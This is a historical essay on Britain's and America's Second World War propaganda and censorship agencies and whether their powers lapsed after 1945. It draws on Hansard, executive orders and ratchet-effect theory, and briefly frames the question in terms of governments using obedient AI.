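# Wartime propaganda ministries in democracies and what happened to their powers after 1945

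## The wartime information agencies and the question they raise

During the Second World War, the British and American governments set up agencies to manage war news, promote official messages, censor the press and open private mail. Britain's Ministry of Information (MOI), which handled publicity and press censorship, opened in September 1939. The United States divided the work between the Office of Censorship, opened in December 1941, and the Office of War Information (OWI), opened in June 1942. Both American agencies closed in the autumn of 1945, and the MOI closed in March 1946.

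It is disputed whether the agencies' powers ended when the agencies closed. The dispute bears on the broader question of whether a democracy can adopt strong tools for controlling opinion in an emergency and then give them up. Propaganda here means organised government communication, true or false, meant to shape what people believe or do. An emergency media power is a legal or practical power over news, broadcasting, mail or publicity that a government justifies by war or another emergency.

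The same question now arises about obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does what those who control it want, whatever their purpose. A government could use it to write official messages, screen what people publish and read their correspondence, with far fewer people than such work used to need. In a crisis, the government might promise to stop once the danger had passed. Britain and the United States made roughly that promise in the 1940s. The MOI's task was to promote the national case "in time of war", and the American censorship statute let the President act "during the present war". These cases are a narrow test, since they cover only two countries and both won the war, but eighty years of later history show whether the promise was kept.

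### Four kinds of work

A government at war has four information jobs, which are easy to confuse because one body often held several of them. It issues official news, such as communiqués and casualty figures. It promotes messages, such as telling people to save fuel or to believe in victory. It censors certain facts in newspapers and broadcasts. It also inspects private mail and cables, mostly out of public view.

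| Function | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing official news | MOI, dependent on the service departments for military news | OWI for general war news; War and Navy Departments for military news |
| Promoting messages | MOI at home and in Allied and neutral countries; Political Warfare Executive in enemy territory | OWI at home and in most of the world; separate bodies for Latin America and for secret propaganda |
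| Censoring publication | MOI, except for some months in 1939–40 | Office of Censorship, through voluntary codes; armed forces at the source |
| Inspecting mail and cables | MOI | Office of Censorship |

In wartime, the armed forces usually had the most power over official news because they held the facts first. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt told a press conference that war news must be true and must not help the enemy, and that the heads of the War and Navy Departments would decide what to release. According to ibiblio's *Informing the Public*, a chapter from a history of the American war administration, Elmer Davis, the radio news commentator who headed OWI, had no intention of interfering with the departments' communiqués. He did meet Army and Navy officials daily to press for fuller disclosure. The MOI's censors had a similar problem. Military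 History Matters' *Information at War* (2026), a review of the Oxford history of the ministry, describes them as standing between editors who wanted full access and services that wanted to release as little as possible.

The MOI's promotional work included posters, pamphlets, films, exhibitions and broadcasts. It had major centres in Buenos Aires, Cairo and Delhi, and produced about 1,800 official films. The Political Warfare Executive, a secret organisation, handled propaganda to enemy territory. The historian Welch (2021), in *A Guide to British Government Information and Propaganda, 1939-2009*, describes this geographical split as the main division of labour between the two. American responsibilities were less clearly divided. Nelson Rockefeller, the Coordinator of Inter-American Affairs, fought successfully to keep Latin America outside OWI's control. The Office of Strategic Services,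 the wartime intelligence agency, retained responsibility for secret propaganda under an agreement of spring 1944. In March 1943, Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9312 on the Office of War Information* gave each theatre commander control over propaganda in his area of operations.

Both countries relied mainly on voluntary press censorship, in which editors followed official guidance on what to withhold but had no general legal duty to submit copy. In Britain, the Defence Regulations backed this guidance. Ministers made them under the wartime emergency powers acts, and they had the force of law. The MOI also censored the BBC. On the evening of 11 September 1939, in the second week of the war, the ministry called in the police to try to hold back news that the British Army was deploying to France. The police seized entire print runs from warehouses and stopped trains leaving London. Later that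 night the ministry cleared the story for release.

The American codes had weaker legal backing. The Office of Censorship issued the first ones on 15 January 1942. Roosevelt authorized the voluntary system in a letter of 27 January to the office's director, Byron Price, whom he had recruited from the Associated Press. Price's office could answer editors' questions and point out violations, but it could not compel a newspaper to leave anything out. OWI had even less to do with suppression, and in November 1942 it agreed with Price's office that it would never ask a newspaper or broadcaster to withhold an item.

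Mail and cable inspection was compulsory and applied to private people. In *Executive Order 8985* (1941), Roosevelt directed Price to censor communications between the United States and any foreign country "in his absolute discretion". Anyone who wilfully evaded the censors risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine under the *First War Powers Act, 1941*. Besides stopping leaks, examiners gathered intelligence on enemy shipping, sabotage, new industrial developments and attempts to evade export controls. The statute did not cover ordinary domestic letters.

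The table leaves out one power, that of withholding information. As ibiblio's chapter observes, every information agency was in one sense a censor, because it chose what to issue and how. A department needs no censorship law to do this, and it can continue after a censorship office closes.

### The precedent of the First World War

Both governments had done this work before, and people had bad memories of it. In 1914 Britain created a secret War Propaganda Bureau at Wellington House in London. Its head, Charles Masterman, enlisted Thomas Hardy, Rudyard Kipling, H. G. Wells and other well-known writers to win over neutral opinion, above all in the United States. A separate Press Bureau handled censorship, and the Defence of the Realm Act gave the government wide powers to stop information it judged harmful to the war effort. Wellington House became part of a Department of Information in 1917,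 which became the first Ministry of Information in February 1918.

The minister was Lord Beaverbrook, owner of the *Daily Express*. Another newspaper owner, Lord Northcliffe of *The Times*, ran propaganda to enemy countries. Critics in politics and the press saw the arrangement as an attempt by the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, to control the newspapers. Welch dates the ministry's dissolution to December 1918, six weeks after the fighting stopped, although its last minister formally held office until 10 January 1919.

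In the United States, President Woodrow Wilson appointed George Creel to chair the Committee on Public Information. Creel's office was the central source for all war information, including releases from the State, War and Navy Departments. It also set the rules for voluntary press censorship, so Creel oversaw both the government's publicity and its requests to withhold news.

After 1918 the British public came to believe that propagandists had used patriotic slogans to hide conditions at the front and had invented stories of enemy atrocities. Welch writes that Britain emerged from the war with the doubtful distinction of having used propaganda better than any other nation, and that its own government came to regard the practice as politically dangerous and even immoral in peacetime. An official of the 1920s called propaganda "a good word gone wrong". Planners still drew on guidelines that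 the Press Bureau had written in 1918 when they designed a new ministry in the late 1930s.

By then critics had a worse comparison available: Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry in Berlin. According to *A Guide to the Microfilm Edition of Information Control and Propaganda* (Culbert and Mitchell, 1986), an introduction to OWI's records, Roosevelt did not want a central office that critics could liken to Goebbels's. Members of Congress feared that a government information agency would work for Roosevelt's re-election. British suspicion surfaced in July 1940, when popular newspapers discovered that the MOI was sponsoring surveys of public opinion and named the interviewers "Cooper's Snoopers", after the minister, Duff Cooper. The ministry's own reports on morale recorded complaints that Britain was coming to resemble the state it was fighting.

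### Founding and size

British planning for a wartime information ministry began in secret in October 1935, under the Committee of Imperial Defence. A trial run during the Munich crisis of 1938, with 71 officials in temporary rooms, went so badly that the committee considered dropping the scheme. The Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, announced the plan to Parliament in June 1939, and the ministry opened on 4 September, the day after Britain declared war. But on 9 October the government took press relations and censorship away from it, and about two weeks later announced plans to cut the ministry's staff by a third.

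Sir John Reith, a former head of the BBC, became Minister of Information in January 1940 and regained control of censorship for the ministry that spring. Welch sees this as correcting a mistake of the First World War, when censorship and publicity had been separate. In his view, controlling news and spreading positive messages had to work together.

American officials drew the opposite lesson from much the same history. The plan for wartime censorship that Roosevelt approved in June 1941 called for a director with no responsibility for issuing information. Creel had held both jobs, and the British experience of combining them had not, in the words of ibiblio's chapter, "been particularly happy". As a result, the United States had two agencies, which had different legal foundations and closed separately, while in Britain a single ministry held most of the functions when it closed.

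The US Congress passed the First War Powers Act on 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor. Section 303 allowed the President to censor foreign communications, and Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship by executive order the next day. But he left publicity to overlapping agencies for another six months. In March 1942 the director of the Bureau of the Budget complained to him about duplicated news coverage and contradictory official statements about rubber.

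On 13 June 1942, Roosevelt finally merged four of these bodies, which had over 2,000 people between them, into OWI through *Executive Order 9182*. The order required the new director to run information programmes "at home and abroad" and let him issue directives binding on federal departments. It gave him no authority over newspapers, film studios or commercial radio networks. In practice, Culbert and Mitchell report, OWI could not make even the existing information bureaus follow its directives and never had Roosevelt's support when it tried.

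By 1944 the MOI had more than 7,000 staff. The American organisations were larger. Just before the German surrender, OWI's Overseas Branch alone had more than 8,400 employees, about half of them foreign citizens hired locally for minor jobs. The Office of Censorship peaked earlier, at 14,462 people in February 1943, according to its official report, cited in McDaniel's *The war on words* (1972). Most were postal censors. They included teachers, housewives, bankers and writers, and more women than men, because so many men were in the armed forces. The office also monitored some 350,000 overseas cables and telegrams and 25,000 international telephone calls a week.

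From July 1943 the Overseas Branch received 92 per cent of OWI's appropriation. Judged by these staff and budget figures, the American effort consisted largely of reading letters that crossed the border and addressing foreigners, rather than making the posters and newsreels for the home audience that people commonly picture. But headcount is a poor guide to influence. A small press division that thousands of editors obeyed could have affected what Americans knew more than the many people who opened mail.

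### Four views of what happened next

An agency's work can continue after the agency closes. Its staff, functions or methods may pass to a peacetime organisation, known as a successor body. A government may also keep a standby power, which is unused but remains in law or in a plan so that the government can activate it in a later emergency. The ratchet effect is the claim that government powers grow in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier level. A closing date alone cannot rule out any of these, so people who agree on the dates of 1945 and 1946 still disagree about what those dates mean.

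The most favourable view is that Britain and the United States gave the powers back, since they closed the agencies soon after victory and ended censorship. Sceptics reply that the powers survived under other names, in successor bodies and in secret work that continued after the public closures. Others argue that the agencies relied so much on persuasion and requests that there was little control of opinion to give back, and that closing them therefore shows little about whether a government would give up stronger powers. A fourth view is that the outcome depended on the legal terms of the original grant, especially whether it included a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date or after a set event unless the legislature renews it.

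## The view that democracies gave the powers back

Well-documented dates support the most favourable view. By late 1944, Britain's Minister of Information was telling Parliament that his ministry would end. American censors stopped work the day after President Harry Truman announced Japan's surrender, and Truman ordered the closure of OWI about two weeks later. The MOI had closed by the spring of 1946. The dates don't show why the governments acted, which matters because some of the possible reasons would hold in another emergency and others might not.

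### Britain's long notice of closure

Members of Parliament were asking about the MOI's future by June 1943, almost two years before Germany surrendered. According to Hansard (1943), the Liberal MP Geoffrey Mander asked whether the government had decided to keep the ministry after the war. Rupert De la Bère, a Conservative, wanted an assurance that it would not survive to explain government policy. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and deputy prime minister, replied that the government had not decided. Mander told him that no action could be more popular than closing the ministry as soon as the war was over, and De la Bère wanted it gone "lock, stock and barrel".

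Brendan Bracken, the minister, did nothing in Parliament to save the ministry. He was a newspaperman and confidant of Churchill's who had taken over in July 1941 as the fourth minister in two years, and Military History Matters credits him with bringing the ministry stability. He could have used that success to argue for a peacetime role, but he joked about the ministry's end instead. When an MP asked on 1 November 1944 when it would dissolve, Bracken replied that he "must not anticipate the blessings of peace" (Hansard, 1944). Two weeks later, another MP referred to the government's decision to wind up the ministry when hostilities ended. Bracken accepted the description and said that the Foreign Office would take over the ministry's work in the United States (Hansard, 1944). In December the journalist and MP Tom Driberg asked whether the dissolution would follow the defeat of Germany or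 of Japan. Bracken did not know, and replied that "it is unusual for victims to select the date for their own execution" (Hansard, 1944).

Bracken's jokes about dissolving the Ministry of Information (MOI) were not binding. When Driberg asked again in January 1945, he pointed out that Bracken had "repeatedly announced in advance" the dissolution, but Hansard (1945) records that Attlee had no statement to make. According to Hansard, Bracken also told one MP that the ministry's Films Division would end with the ministry, but that government film-making was older than the MOI and might go on without it. Still, his repeated announcements led the public to expect the ministry to close, and a later government would have had to disappoint them to keep it open. The Spectator, in *The M.O.I. and After* (1944), praised Bracken's work and treated it as certain that the ministry in its present form would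 disappear as soon as the war ended.

Some of the ministry's own staff regretted this. MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* reproduces one regional office's account of its work. The office believed that no other agency had carried out adult education in workplaces on anything like the same scale. Its staff thought it unfortunate, at the end of the war, that the ministry had received its money for war propaganda.

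The government gave a firmer answer about timing on 6 June 1945, a month after Germany's surrender. Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons that the government would probably need to keep the Ministry of Information on a reduced scale during the war against Japan. After that, each department would be responsible for its own publicity policy. According to Hansard, Anderson called this an assumption for planning purposes and warned that no government could commit its successors on this.

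Labour won the general election in July 1945, Attlee became Prime Minister, and Japan surrendered in August. On 24 October, Attlee told the Commons that the future of the Ministry of Information was still under consideration. According to Hansard, the MP Kenneth Lindsay said in the same exchange that he supposed the home side of the ministry "may well peter out". He asked Attlee to protect the overseas side until the government had also settled the future of the BBC and of the British Council, the body that promoted British culture abroad. Attlee agreed, and nobody in the exchange asked him to keep the home side.

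Attlee announced on 17 December 1945 that the government would close the MOI. His reasons, as Hansard reports them, were administrative. Each minister had to be responsible for their own department's information policy. A central office would handle some technical work, mainly in production, because it would be wasteful for each department to organise its own. Overseas publicity needed co-ordination, which would broadly fall to the Foreign Office. None of this, in his view, required a separate minister. The government would keep the ministry open until the new organisation was ready and offer qualified staff the chance to transfer.

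Attlee's statement to the Commons is the main British document for the view that democracies gave the powers back, but it supports only part of that view. He said that the information services, though much smaller than in wartime, had "an important and permanent part in the machinery of government". The central office he promised became the Central Office of Information. He clearly gave up having a minister whose whole job was information, along with much of the wartime scale.

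Two Conservative MPs then asked about control. Oliver Stanley asked which minister would be responsible for the central office. Attlee put off answering, and said that questions about information policy should go to the ministers concerned. Viscount Hinchingbrooke asked for an assurance that the new arrangements would leave the BBC's independence unaltered. "I can give that assurance," Attlee replied. During the war the MOI had censored the BBC, and the Minister of Information had answered for it in Parliament. Attlee reminded MPs that in peacetime the Postmaster General had answered certain technical questions about the BBC, and that the Commons did not generally question ministers about its programmes. He also expected the BBC's charter to come up for review the next year. His assurance was a brief public commitment, made before the government had settled the formal arrangements.

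Britain's Ministry of Information closed in March 1946, seven months after Japan's surrender. In 1918 the equivalent interval had been six weeks. Attlee's government used the seven months to decide which functions to keep. The emergency laws behind the wartime controls lapsed on a separate timetable.

### The American orders

The United States moved faster and ended its most intrusive power first. *News Censorship* (1945), a Washington cable of 15 August printed in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, reported that voluntary news censorship and all censorship of international communications ended that day. Byron Price thanked the press for its patriotism and "patient co-operation".

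Truman's formal order, Executive Order 9631 of 28 September, confirms the date. In *Termination of the Office of Censorship* (1945), Truman noted that the censoring of communications had already stopped at his direction, and he preserved only proceedings and penalties that dated from before 16 August. He kept the office open until the close of business on 15 November only to wind up its affairs, and its property, records and remaining staff then went to the Treasury to finish that work. The censors had therefore stopped reading letters three months before their office legally closed. This is the best single piece of evidence from either country for the favourable view, although the secret interception of telegrams continued by another route.

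Accounts of OWI's closure disagree about the date. The chapter hosted by ibiblio puts the abolition at 31 August 1945, the day Truman signed the order. But the Truman Library's text of *Executive Order 9608* shows that OWI closed in steps. On 31 August, its foreign information work moved to a temporary service in the State Department, and a few smaller functions moved to the Bureau of the Budget. Its remaining functions ended at the close of business on 15 September, which is the best date for the end of OWI's work. The director stayed on to wind up the office's affairs until its legal abolition on 31 December.

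| Activity | When the work ended or moved | Legal end of the body |
|---|---|---|
| US press and radio codes, and censorship of foreign mail and cables | Ended 15 August 1945 | Office of Censorship: 15 November 1945 |
| OWI's foreign information work | Moved to the State Department 31 August 1945 | OWI: 31 December 1945 |
| OWI's remaining functions | Ended 15 September 1945 | OWI: 31 December 1945 |
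| British home and overseas publicity | Continued in the MOI until its successors were ready | MOI: March 1946 |

In a statement issued with the order, Truman distinguished publicity at home from information work abroad (Truman Library, 1945). He said OWI's domestic task of explaining government programmes with the help of the press, radio and film companies was "no longer as necessary as it was", and that each agency would now deal with private media directly. He considered foreign information work, which included the radio service Voice of America, an integral part of foreign relations and wanted a continuing programme. He promised that it would supplement private American news and film companies abroad, not compete with them.

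Truman gave a limited reason for ending OWI's domestic work. He thanked the office for an "invaluable service" and did not criticise the idea of a government office organising wartime publicity. A later president could have agreed with his whole statement and still thought such work necessary again.

### Did public resistance close the agencies?

A stronger version of the favourable view holds that the powers ended because people in a democracy resisted them. Its evidence is the row over "Cooper's Snoopers" in 1940, the resignation of a group of OWI writers in April 1943, and Congress's cut to OWI's domestic budget three months later. The powers may instead have ended because victory removed the threat, because newspaper owners wanted the government out of their field, or because opposition parties feared that their rivals would control a publicity machine.

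Timing helps to distinguish these explanations. Victory cannot explain a cut made in the middle of the war, and resistance does little to explain the end of an activity that continued for years after the protests.

The Wartime Social Survey, which caused the British row, sent interviewers from door to door. *Cooper's Snoopers*, a news report from London in August 1940, put the staff at about 60 and the average interviewer's visits at eight houses a day. The *Daily Herald*, which had exposed the survey, likened its methods to the Gestapo's. In the Commons on 1 August, according to Hansard (1940), Sir Archibald Southby argued that the interviewers must be spreading "a certain amount of propaganda". He thought his own postbag gave him a very good cross-section of opinion in his constituency. Duff Cooper answered that there was a limit to what he could learn from MPs. He dismissed the campaign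 as "a Press stunt", according to the Manawatu Standard's *Social Survey* (1940), and advised the government to continue the survey.

Some critics were worried about surveillance. On 7 August the Labour MP Richard Stokes asked whether information about the survey's sources reached the Home Office or the Swinton Committee, a secret body that dealt with internal security. According to Hansard, Cooper answered that the survey's staff detached names and addresses from the answers and destroyed them once they had checked the interviewer's work. He added that MPs could read the summary reports. Other members were defending their own position as the channel for public opinion. One suggested that a cross-section of the House of Commons would be cheaper. According to Hansard (1941), Sir Percy Hurd was still asking the ministry a year later to leave the public to raise its grievances through elected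 representatives.

The survey was still running in June 1941, when Cooper told Hurd that 42 people were studying and reporting on public opinion, at a cost of £4,400 a quarter, as Hansard records. In December 1944 Driberg listed it among the MOI's activities that were "likely to be of permanent value" and asked which department would inherit it. MPs had also stopped watching the ministry closely. When Bracken opened the debate on its budget in June 1944, he complained, in Hansard's report, that about two years had passed since the House last discussed it. The protests of 1940 led the ministry to show MPs its reports, which was a useful check, but they have little visible connection with the ministry's closure almost six years later.

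The American resignations fit the resistance claim even less well. In mid-April 1943, fourteen writers, including the Pulitzer Prize winner Henry Pringle, left OWI together, complaining that it did not allow them to tell the truth. In a statement carried by the Press Association's *Writers on Strike*, they blamed "high-pressure promoters" who preferred slick salesmanship to honest information and had turned OWI into an "office of war ballyhoo". Time described the episode as a victory of "soap salesmen" over realists. But the writers also affirmed their faith in Elmer Davis, and they did not object to a government information agency as long as it was honest.

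Davis thought the conflict unavoidable. In his final report to the President, quoted in ibiblio's chapter, he wrote that every ministry of information in a free country attracted brilliant people who insisted on telling the truth as they saw it. He said that as government employees they had to tell it as the President and the Secretary of State saw it, and those who could not accept that had to go. The Educational Screen, a magazine about teaching with film, instead said the writers left because OWI had cut back its pamphlets under attack from a handful of congressmen. If so, the writers wanted more government pamphlets while Congress wanted fewer. Their departure still helped OWI's opponents, because Congress used the internal quarrel as one of its grounds for attacking the Domestic Branch.

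### The budget fight of 1943

Unlike the protesters and the writers, Congress took away part of the Office of War Information's work during the war. According to ibiblio's chapter, four of the agency's publications had angered members of Congress: a tract against inflation, a primer on taxes, a pamphlet called *Negroes and the War*, and a cartoon biography of Roosevelt. The agency's officials admitted a mistake only over the inflation tract.

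John Taber, a Republican from New York, attacked the cartoon biography in the House in early 1943. The Cold War Radio Museum's *Members of Congress Exposed Domestic Government Propaganda*, an article hostile to OWI, reprints his speech and Davis's reply. Taber said a soldier overseas had sent him the 16-page booklet, which he compared to a Tarzan comic strip. He called it political propaganda "designed entirely to promote a fourth term, and a dictatorship". Davis wrote back on 4 March that plans for the booklet predated OWI. The Overseas Branch had issued 561,491 copies, at about two and a half cents each, and had distributed almost all of them abroad. He could see no political propaganda in it, but he conceded that someone had improperly inserted such material into another biography, in OWI's magazine *Victory*.

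*Negroes and the War*, a pamphlet that OWI distributed in 2.5 million copies in the spring of 1943, brought in a different group of opponents. An introduction to OWI's records from the archive publisher ProQuest describes black readers who considered the pamphlet racist and white southerners who saw it as an assault on the customs of the South. Southern congressmen were so angry that they joined northern opponents of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic and social reform. The alliance mattered because the Democrats had a majority in the House, so Republicans could not have defeated OWI alone.

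In June the House voted to abolish the Domestic Branch. Davis threatened to resign unless Congress restored the money, according to a speech by the Pennsylvania Republican Leon Gavin that the Cold War Radio Museum also reprints. The Senate did restore the branch. ibiblio's chapter treats the House vote as a warning gesture, because the House then accepted the Senate's decision, but the warning was expensive. On 1 July the bill went to a joint committee to settle the two chambers' differences, and the Congressional Record (1943) lists Taber among the negotiators for the House.

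In the *National War Agencies Appropriation Act, 1944* (1943), which became law on 12 July, the U.S. Congress gave OWI $33,222,504 for the year. It capped the main allocation for the Overseas Branch at $24 million and that for the Domestic Branch at $2.75 million. Up to $500,000 of the domestic money could go on closing units and paying dismissed staff for unused leave, and no more than $50,000 on the Motion Picture Bureau. Congress also forbade OWI to prepare or publish any pamphlet or other literature for the public within the United States, and it barred extra money from any other source, which kept OWI from making up the cut.

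The Domestic Branch stopped making documentaries, posters and pamphlets and ended the news services in its field offices. From then on it mainly helped other agencies plan campaigns with the press, radio and film industries. Some of the work moved elsewhere, and the Office of Price Administration, which ran price control and rationing, greatly expanded its local information services. Even so, by 1943, two years before Truman closed it, the Office of War Information had lost most of its means of addressing Americans directly.

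The Allies had landed in Sicily only two days before the Act became law, and Japan fought on for another two years, so victory cannot explain the cut. It is therefore the best evidence in either country that a legislature can take back an information power during an emergency. It is less clear whether members were opposing government propaganda or Roosevelt.

In the same Act, Congress gave the Office of Censorship $27.8 million, about ten times the cap on OWI's domestic work, to go on inspecting foreign mail and cables. Anyone who feared government power over communication in general had more reason to worry about the censors than about OWI's pamphlets. But a member could have had a principled reason to treat them differently, since mail censorship might catch a spy, while pamphlets used voters' own money to persuade them. Congress also capped total salary spending in the War Production Board's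 information division at $203,720, so its dislike of official publicity extended beyond OWI. The censorship funding rules out a general revolt against wartime information powers, but it does not show whether party or principle mattered more to members.

Other votes that summer suggest a partisan motive. The U.S. Congress abolished the National Resources Planning Board, Roosevelt's economic planning agency. On 1 July the House voted 197 to 176 against accepting $45 million for the National Youth Administration, a New Deal programme for young people (Voteview, 1943). Neither body existed to publicise the war, and OWI was one of several targets for the same conservative coalition. The restrictions on OWI also suggest a partisan motive, because they fell most heavily on the branch that addressed American voters, while the Overseas Branch, which had produced the cartoon biography, kept most of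 OWI's money.

Fear of a rival's publicity machine is therefore the best-supported explanation of the 1943 cut, with southern anger over race adding the votes. A defender of the resistance claim can answer that democratic resistance usually works this way: opponents who share control of the budget restrain the government for their own reasons, and the public benefits anyway. This is a good answer, but it narrows the claim, because the restraint depends on the opponents having real power and applies to whatever offends them. In 1943 that included a pamphlet that white southerners saw as a threat to the racial order.

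### Victory, newspaper owners and party rivals

The American fight resumed in 1945. In May, Gavin called for abolishing OWI to save $50 million. In June, according to Time, the House cut its appropriation from $42 million to $18 million, with Republicans leading the attack and the Scripps-Howard newspaper chain urging them on. The cut would have all but ended OWI's activities in Europe and at home. Truman objected that abolishing some of its major functions would be a mistake while the war was "far from over", and Generals George Marshall and Dwight Eisenhower also supported the agency.

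Less than three months later, Truman abolished OWI himself. He had resisted its critics in June, and their case would have been much the same in August. The obvious change was Japan's surrender. The Cold War Radio Museum quotes Truman's later recollection that it would be safe to reduce some war agencies and "drastically cut, or even eliminate, others". This is strong evidence that victory decided when OWI finally closed, although party rivalry had already shrunk the agency.

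The case against newspaper owners is weaker. Scripps-Howard pressed for the 1945 cut, and Truman's promise not to compete with private companies abroad shows that he took their interests seriously. In the House debate in which Taber attacked the cartoon biography, Charles Halleck of Indiana demanded better treatment for newspapers. But he was complaining that officials had not classed them as an essential industry during shortages, not that OWI was taking their business. Owners may have added pressure, but little evidence shows that they decided when OWI closed or what happened to its work.

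In Britain, party rivalry explains even less. The MOI had served a coalition for most of the war, with a Conservative minister and a Labour deputy, so neither party could easily claim that it worked for the other. The government that closed it had just won a large majority and had the most to gain from keeping it. The Spectator thought that the ministry had done little to curtail newspapers' freedom, so in its view they had little freedom to regain.

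The end of the war and the lack of support in Parliament for keeping the ministry's domestic side best fit the British dates. The hostility of the early years may have contributed to that lack of support. But Anderson's plan of June 1945 tied the ministry's life to the war against Japan, so under that plan the ministry would have lasted longer if the war had.

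## The view that the powers survived under other names

When Attlee and Truman announced the closures, both promised that some of the work would continue. Sceptics start from those promises and argue that an agency's staff, skills and audiences pass to organisations that outlast the emergency, even though its name and its minister's job disappear.

The view that propaganda powers survived under other names is a specific case of the ratchet effect, the idea that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis. Economists developed this idea to explain public spending and economic controls, so it may not apply to propaganda.

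### How a ratchet works

The idea goes back to the British economists Peacock and Wiseman, who found in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that government spending rose from 9 per cent of gross national product in 1890 to 37 per cent in 1955. Spending peaked around each war, then fell back, but settled at a higher level than before.

To explain the jumps in government spending, Peacock and Wiseman argued that voters want more from the government than they are willing to pay for. In quiet times, voters' dislike of taxes holds spending down, but a war makes them accept taxes they would once have thought intolerable. They go on paying these taxes afterwards, so the government can afford things it had long wanted. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. They also described an "inspection effect", in which war draws attention to problems that governments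 and the public had overlooked.

Population growth, rising prices and unemployment could not account for the plateaus, which remained even when Peacock and Wiseman subtracted defence spending and the costs wars leave behind, such as pensions and debt interest. But they did not claim that every upheaval raises spending permanently, and later evidence was mixed. According to *Public Expenditure*, which cites 1969 work by the economist Richard Musgrave, the effect seems to have lasted only briefly in Britain and West Germany after the world wars, and to have been weaker in the United States.

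The American economist Robert Higgs applied the idea to government authority as well as money. In *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, Higgs (1985) divided an emergency into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a period at full size, retrenchment and a new normality. He developed the theory in his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). His definition is stricter than the popular version because it requires government to end up larger than it would have become without the crisis and to stay larger indefinitely.

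Suppose a government spends 100 a year on publicity, and the figure grows by 3 per cent annually. After six years it would reach 119, but a war pushes it to 1,000 instead. If spending then falls to 119, it has fully returned to its peacetime path, although it is still above the prewar level. If it falls only to 300, the return is partial. Defenders of the government can truthfully say that it cut spending by 70 per cent, and sceptics that it still spends two and a half times what it would have spent in peace. Ten years later the peacetime path would have reached 160. If actual spending is also about 160 by then, the war has had no lasting effect on the budget.

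Retrenchment can stop early because officials trained during the war know the work better than anyone who wants to cut it, and because the war creates clients who benefit from that work. Higgs accepted this explanation but thought it incomplete, and he put more weight on changed beliefs. Officials improve the controls with practice, some people build careers around them, and the public sees that the worst predictions did not come true. In one of his examples, warnings that one control would lead to another lost credibility because Americans saw that the government could decide who got aluminium and rubber without nationalising the news media.

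Ideas can also outlast organisations. Higgs noted that the union rights recognised by America's War Labor Board in 1918 returned almost unchanged in laws of 1933 and 1935. According to Welch, the planners of Britain's second Ministry of Information too readily assumed that First World War methods would also work against Nazism.

Budgets are an imperfect measure of whether these powers survived. Higgs distinguished a government that spends more on its usual tasks from one that gains wider authority, and either can happen without the other. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of the Social Security Act of 1935, which widened the American government's power about two decades before it had a major effect on spending. Similarly, a small office that can order an editor to drop a story has much more authority than one that spends heavily on posters but cannot give anyone orders.

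### Britain's Central Office of Information

The Central Office of Information (COI) replaced the MOI in April 1946. Ministries decided what they wanted to publicise, and the COI's journalists, film directors, designers and artists produced the material. As Welch explains, the COI never had its own minister. This gave it considerable independence but left it with little political support.

In some regional offices, the main change was the name on the letterhead. MOI Digital reproduces a letter of 17 July 1946 from T. A. H. Scott, the chief regional officer in Nottingham, enclosing a history of the ministry in his region. The letter was on COI paper and addressed to a COI official at Senate House, the London building that had been the ministry's headquarters. The Cambridge office sent its history in November, also under the COI's name. Some staff did leave, including one region's information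 officer and press officer. A staff list on MOI Digital shows that both finished in June 1946, three months after the ministry closed.

One of these regional histories, written by a former journalist, contains a plea for a permanent central information service. He thought it could play a vital part "in the normal life of the British people" as well as in another emergency. His case, which MOI Digital reproduces, illustrates most of the mechanisms in the ratchet theory. His staff had learned that journalists would rather have help getting their own stories than receive official handouts. The ministry's film units, which carried petrol generators to village halls, had found audiences who had never seen a film. He also expected people to need countless new laws explained to them in peacetime. If war came again, he wrote, a new ministry could start with the essentials and skip the early mistakes.

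People who work for a service usually think it valuable, so this is weak evidence that Britain needed one. It is better evidence that wartime work gave officials a reason to want the work to continue, and arguments for continuing it. It is unclear whether those arguments influenced ministers, since Attlee's stated reasons for creating the central office were administrative.

In October 1946 Brigadier Harry Mackeson, a Conservative MP, asked what the government was spending on "publicity agents". According to Hansard (1946), the Treasury minister Glenvil Hall replied that information staff in Britain had cost £545,714 in the first half of that year. In the first half of 1938 they had cost 9.2 per cent of that, or about £50,000.

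Spending on information staff had therefore risen almost elevenfold in eight years, far more than prices. Ordinary growth would explain the rise only if spending had increased by about 35 per cent every year from 1938. The comparison somewhat exaggerates what lasted, since the ministry was still open for the first three months of 1946. Hall gave no figure for the height of the war, so his answer does not show how far spending had fallen. Because spending was still far above its pre-war level, a partial return best describes Britain in 1946.

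The new arrangement also made publicity spending harder to follow. In March 1947 another Conservative, Alfred Bossom, asked what each department had spent on posters, printing, films and similar work. Hansard (1947) records that Hall needed three sets of figures, for the departments, the Stationery Office and the COI, and could not readily say how the COI's spending divided between departments. This matters for democratic control because a British MP who objected to government publicity in 1947 first had to trace the spending, whereas the US Congress could cut OWI's domestic work in a single budget vote in 1943.

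Later growth is harder to attribute to the war, because ministers chose to expand an office they had inherited. Terra Media's *COI spending* gives the office's net spending as £2.1 million in the year to March 1958 and, in a revised figure, £5.2 million in the year to March 1962. Part of the money went on film and television material promoting Britain overseas, for which the Treasury allocated about £713,000 in the year to March 1961 and £1.2 million three years later. The Foreign Office had taken over co-ordinating overseas publicity in 1946, so this work too was split between a policy department and a production office.

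At its height the COI produced 3,000 publications a year. Its campaigns covered drink-driving, AIDS, crime prevention and, in *Protect and Survive*, what to do in a nuclear attack. Most people either had never heard of the office or thought it harmless. Welch calls this benign view "a consciously constructed self-delusion". He argues that governments used the COI to justify greater intervention in people's lives, on a scale the generation between the wars could not have imagined. He may be right about the scale, but a film telling drivers not to drink is a poor example of opinion control, because it gives its reason openly and viewers can ignore it or argue with it.

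The coalition government elected in 2010 froze most spending on marketing, and the COI, the main British successor body, closed on 30 December 2011 after 65 years. Its remaining functions passed to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, and the ministries kept their own press offices, so official publicity continued.

### America's overseas broadcasting

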